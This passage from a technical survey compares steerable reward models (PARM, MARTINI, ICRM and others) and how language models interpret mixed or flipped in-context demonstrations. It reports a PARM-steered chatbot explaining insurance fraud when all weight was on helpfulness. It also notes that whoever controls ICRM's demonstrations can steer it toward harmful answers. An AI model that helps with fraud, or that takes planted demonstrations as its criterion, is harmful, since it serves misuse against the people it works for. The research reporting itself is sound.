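The methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in both tests, and PARM's lead over GenARM is similar, at 14% in the first and 12% in the second. But PARM's lead in mean inner product fell from 224% to 54%, mostly because GenARM's figure more than doubled. The second test capped answers at 512 tokens, half the earlier limit.

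In the original PARM test with 65-billion-parameter Alpaca as the chatbot, PARM's hypervolume was only 6% higher than GenARM's (121.7 against 114.8). PARM's lead was 85% (82.1 against 44.4) in a test with three objectives, helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, where a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. In a three-objective test that Xie and colleagues ran with larger models, PARM led by 22%.

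The time PARM saves also depends on the size of the chatbot relative to the reward model. With three objectives, PARM trains a third as many parameters as GenARM, 1.5 million against 4.6 million in the test with small models. Generation time fell by only 19% in that test, from 48.4 to 39.0 seconds for 512 tokens, because the chatbot does most of the computing. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, the time for 128 tokens fell by 53%, from 18.6 to 8.7 seconds.

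Weights in the middle of the trade-off curve can produce strange answers. When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, the chatbot steered by PARM explained how when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all of it was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it offered steps to reduce the risk of getting caught and then advised the user to make accurate claims.

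UniARM uses as many trainable parameters as PARM but starts from a written description of each objective. The model turns each description into a list of numbers and mixes the lists according to the user's weights. It then uses the mixture to rescale and shift features that all the objectives share. Training also includes a loss on a single overall label, computed from the weighted scores of existing reward models. Without this loss the hypervolume was 123.5, so most of the gain over PARM came from the new adapter. Reward models both labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so part of any improvement could come from imitating those models' mistakes.

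### MARTINI: learning the combination from feedback

A user may have several relevant scores but not know how to weigh them. MARTINI, the method in *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026), uses a small amount of feedback to learn how to combine them. It treats the scores as surrogates, meaning cheap but imperfect clues to one hidden quantity that is expensive to measure. In drug research, for example, the hidden quantity might be how strongly a molecule binds to a protein in the laboratory.

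MARTINI fits a composition function g that takes the surrogate scores of a candidate and returns one number, g(R₁, …, R_k). The surrogates themselves stay fixed. The training loss depends on the kind of feedback:

- If the feedback consists of numerical ratings, the loss is the average squared difference between g and the rating.
- If it consists of rankings, the loss is the negative log probability of the observed rankings under the Plackett-Luce model. This extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best candidate first, then the best of the rest, and so on.

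The function can be a weighted sum or a small neural network. A network could select the missed compromise, for example by learning roughly the product of the two scores, which is 0.16 for (0.4, 0.4) and 0 for the other two candidates. It can also prefer a candidate that scores worse on every surrogate. This is sometimes right, because a surrogate such as a fluency score is an imperfect measure of quality, and beyond some point a higher score may be a bad sign.

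Sargood and colleagues prove that the squared error of any composition has two parts. One is the distance between g and the best possible prediction from the surrogates, and better fitting can reduce it. The other is the variation in the hidden quantity that the surrogates don't explain, which no choice of g can remove. When steering is weak, the mismatch between the steered output and the ideal output is roughly proportional to this squared error.

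The experiments used image, text and protein generators. In the image test, four existing scores were the surrogates, and a larger reward model was the hidden judge. MARTINI learned from 32 ratings for each combination of image class and text prompt. In the main comparison, which covered 7 of the 19 combinations, its average hidden reward was 1.27 from the target, compared with 2.57 for the best single surrogate and 2.73 for an equal-weight sum. Tuning relied partly on the hidden judge, whose scores on reference samples helped set the steering strength for each combination.

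On 186 protein-ligand complexes, a combination fitted to laboratory measurements raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 61.8% to 64.5%, but the share that were physically valid, whether or not they were accurate, fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

On held-out feedback, a weighted sum did best for images, with either rankings or numerical ratings, and for text with rankings. The neural network did best only for text with numerical ratings. The protein test also used a weighted sum, with weights taken from correlations.

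Once g is fitted, MARTINI gives one balance, as a static reward model does. Changing the balance requires new feedback and another fit, though a few dozen ratings may be enough.

### Putting the criterion into words

Instead of choosing numbers, a user can describe what a good answer looks like. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, combine the two by attaching a numerical strength to a written preference. Their method needs no separate reward model. A language model computes the log probability of each candidate answer twice, with the preference in its input and without it. Leaving aside an optional discount for later tokens, the score is

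(1 − λ) × log P(answer | question) + λ × log P(answer | question, preference).

At λ = 1, the score is the ordinary log probability with the preference included. Larger values give more weight to how much the preference raises an answer's probability.

Suppose a student asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and adds that they dislike games. A quiz app has a log probability of −40 without the preference and −43 with it. A study group has −44 and −43.5. The app scores slightly higher at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 the app scores −46 and the study group −43, so the study group ranks first.

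Zhang and colleagues used λ = 20 as the default. On PrefEval, a benchmark of answers to users with stated preferences, choosing the best of 16 answers this way raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 67.0 to 74.1. Performance rose and then fell as λ increased, which suggests that too much emphasis on the preference harms the answer to the question. A single benchmark score doesn't separate the two effects, so the experiment doesn't trace a trade-off curve.

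The written preference also has to remain prominent. When 100 turns of other conversation separated the preference from the question, the best-of-16 method's score fell to 5.6, compared with 4.0 without the method.

A written criterion can also be given to a judge model, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges and ordinary reward models follow a description of the user. It invents 288 users by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise. Crossing these users with 24 conversations, 4 style variations and 6 types of comparison gives 165,888 preference pairs.

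GPT-4o wrote the responses. To make sure each pair had a recognizable right answer, Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given just the relevant value and style. They then gave six other models the whole profile, which contained about 200 value statements and 4 style statements. The best model's accuracy was 42% with no profile and about 75% with the full one.

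The 25-point gap suggests that models have trouble finding the one statement that matters among 200. Some of the gap may arise because GPT-4.1 set the 100% standard and the six tested models include much smaller ones. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini when the profile included values, but it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

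The benchmark also includes conflicting pairs, in which one response fits the user's values and the other fits the user's preferred style. When the instructions gave no order of priority, the models favored style by 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when the profile contained only four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the values section doesn't explain it. Accuracy was higher when the instructions gave the correct order. Listing everything the user cares about is therefore not enough to set the balance, because the models apply their own priorities when none are given.

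Written criteria also give coarser control than numerical weights, which can be adjusted in small steps. An instruction such as "Put safety first" ranks safety above helpfulness but doesn't specify how much helpfulness the user would give up for a little more safety.

### What the user and developer must supply

GenARM and PARM require developers to name the objectives before training and to collect labeled pairs for each one. If a user later asks for honesty, a GenARM developer can train one more reward model and leave the others unchanged, while a PARM developer has to retrain the shared model. MARTINI can combine only the scores it already has, so if none of them carries information about honesty, feedback cannot add it. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues) also steers by a set of attributes, but its set goes beyond helpfulness and harmlessness.

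Written criteria are more open-ended, since a user can describe an objective that no developer anticipated. But the user has to be able to state each criterion and its priority over others. An experienced editor may reliably pick the better of two answers without being able to give a rule for the choice. ICRM is designed to work directly from such choices.

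## Steering by examples: how a reward model reads its criterion from demonstrations

A reward model that works from a user's choices has to infer the criterion from a few demonstrations and apply it to new answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues compress the demonstrations into a list of numbers before scoring any answers, while ICRM takes the full text of the demonstrations as part of its input.

### Averaging the examples

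The model that Kobalczyk and colleagues built is a neural process, a type of network that trains on many small prediction problems so that it can solve a new one from a few observations. Here each problem is one user, whose choices follow a reward function that other users may not share. The model scores a response in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each demonstration into a list of 256 numbers. It takes the chosen option first and the rejected one second, so swapping the labels changes the encoding.
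2. The model averages these lists, position by position.
3. A further network turns the average into a summary of the user, z.
4. A decoder network takes z and a response and returns a score.

In symbols, with h₁ and h₂ for the networks in steps 1 and 3 and g for the decoder,

z = h₂( (1/N) × Σ h₁(chosen, rejected) ), score = g(response, z).

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as in a static model. Because step 2 takes an average, the order of the demonstrations has no effect, and the model accepts any number of them, including none.

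Each round of training picks a user at random, draws up to ten of that user's choices as demonstrations, and computes the Bradley-Terry loss on 20 choices by the same user. The demonstrations are the only part of the input that identifies the user, so a model that ignored them would have a high loss wherever users disagree.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the model on their simulation with numbers between 0 and 1, in which two groups of users disagree on half of all pairs. The last column below gives the accuracy of an ideal method, which follows from the simulation's design.

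| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The simulated users never make mistakes, so one pair on which the groups disagree is enough to identify the user's group. The chance that N random demonstrations include no such pair is 0.5^N, and the ideal method stays at 75% only in that case. The neural process gets less out of each example. A single demonstration raises its accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with an average of 12.5 for the ideal method.

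For the experiment on helpfulness and honesty, a frozen language model, Llama-3-8B, converted each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. This experiment's encoder also added an attention layer, which lets the encoding of one demonstration depend on the others, and summed the results instead of averaging them. Kobalczyk and colleagues plotted the summaries z in two dimensions and found two clusters, one for users who chose by helpfulness and one for those who chose by honesty. The clusters became clearer with more demonstrations. When a third group chose by truthfulness, its cluster was harder to separate from the honesty cluster, probably because the two criteria often favour the same response.

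With plain averaging, a mixed set of demonstrations falls between the clusters of the pure sets. Suppose the encoder represented every helpfulness choice as +1 and every honesty choice as −1. Three helpfulness choices and one honesty choice would then average 0.5. This position reflects the mix ratio, but the scores there depend on the decoder, which was trained only on users with a single criterion in the two-group experiments. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a position between the clusters gives a sensible compromise.

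An average also may not show why a set falls in the middle. One helpfulness choice and one uninformative pair encoded as 0 would also average 0.5. A real encoding has 256 numbers, so it could distinguish a user with mixed preferences from one who has revealed little. With the attention layer, a mixed set doesn't have to fall between the clusters.

In another experiment, Kobalczyk and colleagues used a continuous range of users, each with a different weight on helpfulness and honesty. Accuracy improved across the whole range with more demonstrations. The sampling method favoured extreme weights, and about 41% of users would have put at least 90% of the weight on one objective. A user with balanced weights picks the more helpful response in some conflicting pairs and the more honest one in others, depending on how much the responses differ on each objective. These demonstrations look mixed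 but follow a single consistent rule, unlike a set assembled from two users with opposite rules.

### Putting the examples in the input

ICRM is a language model that reads the demonstrations as text in a fixed template, with no separate encoder for them. Each numbered example contains a prompt, a response labelled "Chosen" and a response labelled "Rejected". A test section after the last example contains the new prompt and one response to score. Hong and colleagues give an illustration in which the example prompt is a question about how to build a bomb and the chosen response is a refusal. They left any instruction to learn from the examples out of the template to limit the influence of its wording.

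Since the test section has room for only one response, comparing two responses takes two runs with the same demonstrations. Each run produces two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. The utility works like an ordinary score. The estimated probability that people prefer response A to response B is

μ = σ(u(A) − u(B)).

With fixed demonstrations, the utilities are also fixed, so ICRM ranks responses exactly as a static reward model would. Each set of demonstrations therefore gives one operating point.

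The text format takes more computation than a summary. A neural process computes z once per user, then runs only the small decoder for each new response. ICRM processes each response in the context of all the demonstrations, although a system can store and reuse the intermediate results for the demonstrations.

The confidence values matter because ICRM describes the true probability of preferring A, p, with a Beta distribution over its plausible values rather than a single number. Beta distributions are a standard family over numbers between 0 and 1, and their two parameters, α and β, behave like counts of evidence for and against. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every value of p is equally plausible. As α grows relative to β, the distribution shifts towards 1.

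Hong and colleagues describe the same distribution by its mean and its concentration:

α = μτ, β = (1 − μ)τ.

The mean μ comes from the utilities. The concentration τ comes from the two confidence values and determines how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. For example, Beta(3, 1) and Beta(30, 10) both have a mean of 0.75, but the first has a τ of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.19, while the second has a τ of 40 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

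Concentration cannot change which response in a pair ICRM ranks higher, because the mean is above 0.5 whenever A has the higher utility, whatever the value of τ. The confidence output therefore affects accuracy only indirectly, through training. It is also used in the formula that turns ICRM's outputs into a reward for reinforcement learning.

The word "variational" in ICRM's name refers to this use of a simple family of distributions to approximate an exact Bayesian answer that would be hard to compute. Some variational methods fit the distribution again for each new case. ICRM is "amortized", meaning the network learns during training to output the distribution's parameters directly, so it needs no fitting for a new user.

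### A loss that penalizes certainty

For a training pair in which annotators chose A, ICRM's loss has two terms:

loss = −E[log p] + (λ/N) × KL( Beta(α, β) ‖ Beta(1, 1) ).

The first is the reconstruction term, where E means the average over the Beta distribution. It is low when the distribution puts most of its weight near 1, in agreement with the annotators. It also penalizes spread. For Beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 0.75, the term is 0.33, while the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.75 is 0.29. As τ grows without limit, the term approaches the Bradley-Terry loss.

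The other term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution is from uniform. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as the model becomes more certain. The developer sets λ, which is divided by the number of demonstrations, N, so the penalty weakens and the model can be more certain when it has more examples.

The two terms pull in opposite directions, as a calculation with λ = 0.1 shows:

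| Distribution | Mean | Reconstruction term | KL divergence | Loss at N = 1 | Loss at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.091 | 1.489 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Beta(101, 1) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 3.625 | 0.372 | 0.033 |
| Beta(161, 1) | 0.994 | 0.006 | 4.088 | 0.415 | 0.032 |

With one demonstration, Beta(11, 1) has the lowest loss, and greater certainty increases the loss. With 16 demonstrations, the best choice is Beta(161, 1).

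These are the exact optima. The February version of the paper proved only that the best μ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the best τ is finite. In the later version, Hong and colleagues solve for both. The proof folds the two terms into a single KL divergence between the model's distribution and a target distribution. That divergence is lowest, at zero, when the two are the same. With a uniform prior the target is Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), so

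μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ* = 2 + N/λ.

At λ = 0.1, one demonstration (N = 1) gives μ* = 11/12 and τ* = 12, with a gap of 2.4 between the two utilities. With 16 demonstrations, μ* is 161/162, τ* is 162 and the gap is 5.1. A larger λ lowers the best mean μ*, which is only 0.75 at λ = 0.5 with one demonstration.

The Bradley-Terry loss has no such stopping point. It pushes towards a wider gap with strength 1 − μ, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain but never becomes negative, so the best gap is infinite for a pair that always gets the same label. In ICRM, the KL penalty pushes back with a strength of roughly λ / (N × τ × (1 − μ)) near certainty. If μ reached 0.999 with τ at 12 and one demonstration, the penalty's push would be about 8, compared with about 0.001 from the loss.

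Hong and colleagues tracked the mean and the concentration during training with three values of λ. The mean rose in every run, and smaller values of λ led to higher means and concentrations late in training, as the formulas predict.

### What the optimum leaves open

The formula for the optimum depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their content. For a training pair with a known label, it gives the confidence the model should have in that label, which is the same whether the 16 demonstrations all favour refusals, all favour compliance or are split evenly. The theorem therefore limits confidence in labels seen during training. It does not prove that ICRM follows the demonstrations, let alone their mix ratio.

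Someone who starts with a uniform distribution and then sees ten people choose A and none choose B ends up with a Beta(11, 1) distribution. With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, the loss treats the annotator's single label as if it were ten identical choices. With 16 demonstrations, it treats the label as if it were 160. All of this evidence concerns the pair being scored, and none of it comes from the choices in the demonstrations.

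Suppose the same demonstrations and the same pair appeared many times in training, and annotators chose A in 70% of the cases. Extending the derivation to these divided labels gives best parameters of 1 + 0.7N/λ and 1 + 0.3N/λ. At N = 16 and λ = 0.1, this is Beta(113, 49), with a mean of 0.70. ICRM's loss can therefore train a model to output a proportion, as the Bradley-Terry loss can. But the 70% is the share of labels on the scored pair. The model would learn to match the share in a mixed set of demonstrations only if the two shares rose and fell together in the training data.

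The concentration in this example is 162, the same as when annotators always choose A. In the ideal case, τ depends only on the number of demonstrations, so a high value doesn't mean that the demonstrations agree with each other or are relevant to the question. A trained network will not match the ideal exactly, and its τ may partly reflect agreement and relevance, although the loss doesn't directly train it to.

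The bound also applies only to the training pairs. During reinforcement learning, a chatbot produces responses unlike any in the training data, and the theorem does not limit the utilities that ICRM gives those responses.

### How ICRM was trained

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. Each training example combined one pair to be scored with up to 16 demonstrations, also drawn from the training data. They trained for a single pass through the data on four graphics processors, with 512 updates of 128 examples each, or about 65,500 examples in total. They excluded inputs longer than 16,384 tokens.

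In training, the demonstrations keep the labels they had in the dataset. The paper mentions no training demonstrations with reversed labels and no training sets that mix opposing criteria, so ICRM was apparently first given these in the tests.

When the neural process is trained, the demonstrations and the scored pairs come from the same user, and a different user would often have chosen differently. But in ICRM's training, the label on the scored pair stays the same whichever demonstrations accompany it, so a model could reach a low loss by ignoring the demonstrations and learning the collection's usual preferences, as a static reward model does.

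If ICRM nevertheless uses its demonstrations, much of that ability probably comes from the underlying language model, which learned to pick up patterns from context before it became a reward model. Hong and colleagues cite research in which in-context learning acts like a small, temporary change to a network's parameters.

### Accuracy with more demonstrations

ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 65.7% with four, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64, so most of the gain came from the first eight. The set of 64 is four times as large as any used in training, so ICRM's ability to use demonstrations extends beyond the set sizes it was trained on. Length limits how many demonstrations it can use in practice, because 64 fit into 16,384 tokens only if they average less than 256 tokens each, including the prompt and both responses.

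With one demonstration, ICRM scores almost ten points below the static Bradley-Terry model, which scores 70.2% with none. With eight demonstrations, ICRM is still 2.6 points behind. On this benchmark, the examples mostly add accuracy that a static model already has. The penalty in the loss doesn't obviously explain ICRM's low score with one demonstration, since a model with the ideal mean of 0.917 at N = 1 would still rank every pair correctly.

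ICRM also has no natural setting for a user who supplies no examples. The weight λ/N is undefined at N = 0, and Hong and colleagues report no RM-Bench result for that case. The neural process, however, trains on empty example sets as well as non-empty ones, and with no examples it falls back on the average preferences of its users.

ICRM's final lead over the static model is only 0.6 points, which is better read as a tie because the figures are averages over four evaluation seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a test) and the results vary from seed to seed. The Bradley-Terry model that Hong and colleagues name in their reinforcement learning experiment has 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as the larger ICRM. If they used the same one as the static model here, the tie is a better result for ICRM than it looks.

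The gains are uneven across domains. In the February version, which used at most 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose by 21.6% in the Chat domain and by about 9% on average over all domains.

Rising accuracy on RM-Bench does not by itself show that the demonstrations steer ICRM. The benchmark's labels never change, so the demonstrations might help ICRM identify the kind of task without setting its criterion. A test of whether they control the direction of its preferences has to change which response counts as correct.

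### Reversing the labels

Hong and colleagues made this change with the reversed versions of SafeRLHF and HHH-Alignment, on which the three static models scored between 8% and 14%. Given demonstrations of the reversed preference, ICRM scored up to 89%. A model that ignored its demonstrations could not do well on both the original and the reversed labels. This result is the best evidence that the examples can set ICRM's criterion, and it is more striking because the training they describe includes no reversals.

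A user of a static model could do as well by picking the lower score, but only if they knew about the reversal. ICRM infers the reversal from the examples, and the decision rule stays the same.

The task is also simple. Once ICRM detects that the labels are reversed, it needs no further information about the user and can reverse its usual preferences. An intermediate balance requires finer control, which success at a complete reversal doesn't guarantee. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that anyone who controls the demonstrations can make the model prefer harmful answers.

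Other reward models that take examples as text have done badly on a similar test. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personalized reward models, which use a user's past comparisons to predict what that user will prefer next. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples without changing the responses. The new labels described a user with the opposite tastes, so a model that relied on them should have reversed its predictions. Only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap changed.

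The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised training accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% for a Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues suspect that when users differ in the questions they ask, a model identifies the type of user from the questions and applies the preferences it learned for that type, without connecting the labels to the responses. Rewording the input to draw attention to the labels did not help.

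It isn't clear why ICRM passes a test that these models fail, and the two experiments differ in models and data. One plausible reason is that ICRM's training offered no such shortcut, because its demonstrations came from a general pool of comparisons and the questions in them did not identify a user. Another is that a preference for harmful answers may be easier to detect than a personal taste. Running the same swap on ICRM and counting how many individual predictions change would make the results easier to compare.

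### Writing the labels into the parameters

Wang and colleagues propose a method that forces the model to use the labels, called Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT). It makes a small, explicit change to the parameters for each user, where in-context learning at most imitates one. For each demonstration, the method takes the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected response, k⁻. It then updates one matrix W in selected layers:

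W ← W + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here η is a step size, and v is a direction the method derives from the weights of the final scoring layer. The formula needs only one pass through the network, without the backpropagation used in ordinary training. After the update, the system can drop the demonstrations from the input, which makes scoring faster.

When the model later scores a response with activation k, the update shifts the layer's output by

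η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)·k.

The shift is positive along v if the new response resembles the chosen example more than the rejected one, and negative if it resembles the rejected one more. Wang and colleagues train the rest of the model on many users beforehand, so that it learns to turn these shifts into suitable scores.

Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the update, so the labels always affect the calculation, whereas they can have no effect when a model only reads them. The updates from several demonstrations add up, and opposing ones partly cancel, much as opposing examples do in the average that a neural process computes. Accuracy was up to 5.85 percentage points higher than that of the best existing methods.

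## What a mixed set of examples tells the model

Cancelling is one way to handle demonstrations that disagree. Whether it is a good way depends on why they disagree.

Suppose a user supplies ten demonstrations in which helpfulness and safety conflict. The chosen response is the more helpful one in seven and the safer one in three. The model then compares two new responses, one of which scores 1 higher on helpfulness and 2 lower on safety. The probability it should give to the more helpful response depends on what the user meant by the 70:30 mix.

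### Weights, populations and noise

The mix might reflect how the user weights the two objectives, with 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The combined margin is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the more helpful response a probability of σ(0.1) = 0.52.

The mix might instead describe a population in which 70% of people judge by helpfulness and 30% by safety. If everyone always picks the response that is better by their own criterion, a randomly chosen person prefers the more helpful response with probability 0.70, whatever the margins. If people choose less predictably, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the probability depends on the margins and is 0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−2) = 0.55.

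A mixed set of examples can also come from a user who has one criterion but labels some examples wrongly. Suppose helpfulness and safety are equally likely to be the criterion at the start, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each example that favours helpfulness multiplies the odds in favour of helpfulness by 9, and each example that favours safety divides them by 9. If seven examples favour helpfulness and three favour safety, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, so the criterion is almost certainly helpfulness. The probability that the user's next label favours the more helpful response is still only 0.90, because that label could also be wrong.

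The same calculations for other mixes, with the simpler version of the population reading, give:

| Demonstrations favouring helpfulness | Weights | Population | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When six out of ten examples agree, the readings differ on which response should win. When nine out of ten agree, the population and noise readings give the same number, so an experiment that used only lopsided mixes could not tell them apart.

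The number of examples also matters under the noise reading. Seventy examples against thirty give odds of 9⁴⁰, while the weights and population shares are the same as for seven against three.

Under the weights reading, the share of helpful choices reveals a user's weight only in combination with the margins. If the more helpful response in every pair were better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on safety, a user with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness would choose it every time, not 70% of the time, and a user with a weight of 0.6 would never choose it. Someone who combines seven pure helpfulness choices with three pure safety choices is using the proportion to set the weight, which works only if the model happens to treat the proportion as a weight.

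Kobalczyk and colleagues assume a population of users, but each set of demonstrations comes from a single user. The ideal prediction averages over the users who could have made those choices:

P(A over B | demonstrations) = Σ P(A over B | user) × P(user | demonstrations).

When every user follows one criterion without mistakes, as in the experiment with helpfulness and honesty, no user could have produced a 70:30 set of conflicting pairs, so the formula gives no answer. With a 10% error rate, the formula becomes the noise calculation above.

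### Flipped labels and mixed prompts

Researchers make mixed sets in two ways that look alike but give the model different information. The first way is to flip some of the labels in preference pairs from a single source. With ten SafeRLHF pairs and a mix ratio of 0.3, the safer response is marked "chosen" in seven pairs and the more harmful one in three. These examples contradict each other, because no rule based only on safety fits all ten.

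Switching from the safety label to the helpfulness label is the same as flipping the safety label only when the two labels conflict. The more harmful of two SafeRLHF responses may also be the less helpful, so flipping the safety label can favor a more harmful response that is no more useful.

The other method combines correctly labelled examples from different kinds of prompt. For the trade-off curve in the February version of their paper, Hong and colleagues drew demonstrations from the "should respond" and "should refuse" subsets of RM-Bench, varying the "should respond" share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Seven benign questions with answers and three bomb questions with refusals don't contradict each other, because they all fit the rule "answer benign questions and refuse harmful ones". So does any other mix of the two.

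Flipping half the labels therefore leaves no information about which direction the user wants. By contrast, an even mix of benign and harmful prompts, all correctly labelled, is the most informative set because it includes plenty of examples of both parts of the rule.

A model that learned the rule would get both subsets right at every mix that included both. If its accuracies shift with the mix, it must be treating the examples partly as evidence of a general preference for answering or refusing. Inferring such a preference is reasonable when all the examples come from one subset, because ten answers to benign questions fit "answer everything" as well as they fit the more careful rule.

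### Whether language models follow proportions

How ICRM handles a mixed set depends largely on its underlying language model, so general research on in-context learning is relevant. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on strings of eight characters. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, such as returning the second character. When a test prompt mixed examples of returning the second character with examples of returning the sixth, the model's probabilities for the two answers followed the proportions of the examples, at about 0.5 each for an even split.

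Large pretrained models followed the mix less closely. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B a prompt with 80 addition examples, 20 each with the answer written in digits, English, French and Spanish. The model gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 0.52 and each of the others between 0.11 and 0.22. Within the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models matched the mix better.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the model's internal representation of a two-task prompt lay roughly on the line between those of the two pure tasks. A neural process that averages its examples would put a mixed set in a similar place. The language model lost this balance after writing its first token, when it usually continued with only one task. ICRM avoids this problem by producing numbers instead of text.

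Coin flips are a simpler test because the population reading gives an exact answer. After h heads in n flips, someone who began with no idea of the coin's bias should expect heads with probability (h + 1) / (n + 2), or 0.67 after seven heads in ten. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that the predictions of fairly small open models moved towards the observed frequency. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to it, but they still didn't fully match after 100.

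The models also gave recent flips more weight. When the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through a sequence, a formula that steadily discounted older flips fitted the models' predictions better than one that counted all flips equally. Suppose, for illustration, that each new example multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. Seven helpful choices followed by three safe ones would then count as 58% helpful, while the same ten choices in reverse order would count as 80% helpful. Anyone who uses the mix ratio to control the trade-off should therefore shuffle the examples.

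Other models overreact to the evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 coin flips to seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1, which is closer to following the majority. The effect of size isn't settled. It ran the other way in the Qwen-1.5 experiment, and Gupta and colleagues found no clear effect.

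Samanta and colleagues also had models read up to 50 of a user's ratings, identify which of four types the user belonged to, and predict another rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they did not reliably use it to predict ratings accurately. A reward model could likewise detect the mix ratio and still fail to apply it to new pairs.

A model that treats all its examples as evidence about a single concept should behave more as the noise reading predicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 128 examples of how a persona, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. As the examples accumulated, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B answered like the persona followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. A formula that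 adds up the evidence for the persona predicted these probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data.

Every example in these prompts matched the persona, so the experiment did not test mixtures. But if opposing examples simply subtract evidence, the result depends on the difference between the two counts, as in the noise calculation. The switch from one criterion to the other would then be more abrupt with more examples.

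### Flipped labels in classification tasks

Experiments with flipped labels measure how much the examples in a prompt can override what a model learned earlier. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) plotted accuracy against the share of flipped labels. In many model families, accuracy fell for large models as the share rose but changed little for small ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern with 16 examples per prompt.

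Small models still often fail to reverse familiar labels. Krishna Kumar (2025) found in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight examples with all their labels flipped, followed the flipped labels on only about 52% of items in two sentiment datasets. A model that followed the majority of its examples would have done so on close to 100%. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate had to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

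How hard it is to learn flipped labels depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn them on tasks that require understanding a given text. Fine-tuning also helps. On a task about following directions, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that plain in-context learning did very poorly with flipped labels, while models fine-tuned on the task with examples in their input did much better.

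ICRM was not trained on reversed labels, but it may have started with a weaker preference to overcome. To avoid built-in preferences, Hong and colleagues trained it from base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. With one demonstration, ICRM scored 68.9% on the original SafeRLHF labels and 54.8% on the reversed ones. A static model with the same original score would get 31.1% on the reversed labels.

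### Training for one reading or another

A developer can train a model to interpret mixed examples in a particular way by choosing which labels it has to predict. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) flipped some labels in the context but kept the labels to be predicted correct, so the best strategy was to treat the minority labels as noise. Small transformers reached 100% accuracy with 20% of the context labels flipped, and still did well with 40% flipped.

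*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) describes a model trained to learn from context that remained robust when only 75% of the example labels were correct. The model may have treated the wrong labels as noise, but the paper suggests that such training makes a model rely less on the labels and more on other features of the examples. A model that ignored the labels would be equally robust to errors in them, but flipping the labels would not steer it.

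Training can also encourage a model to match the proportions in its examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) draws the examples and the outputs to be predicted from the same distribution. If 30% of the outputs in a task are of one kind, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that kind a probability of 30%. A reward model could learn the population reading in the same way if the demonstrations and the pair to be scored came from random members of the same group.

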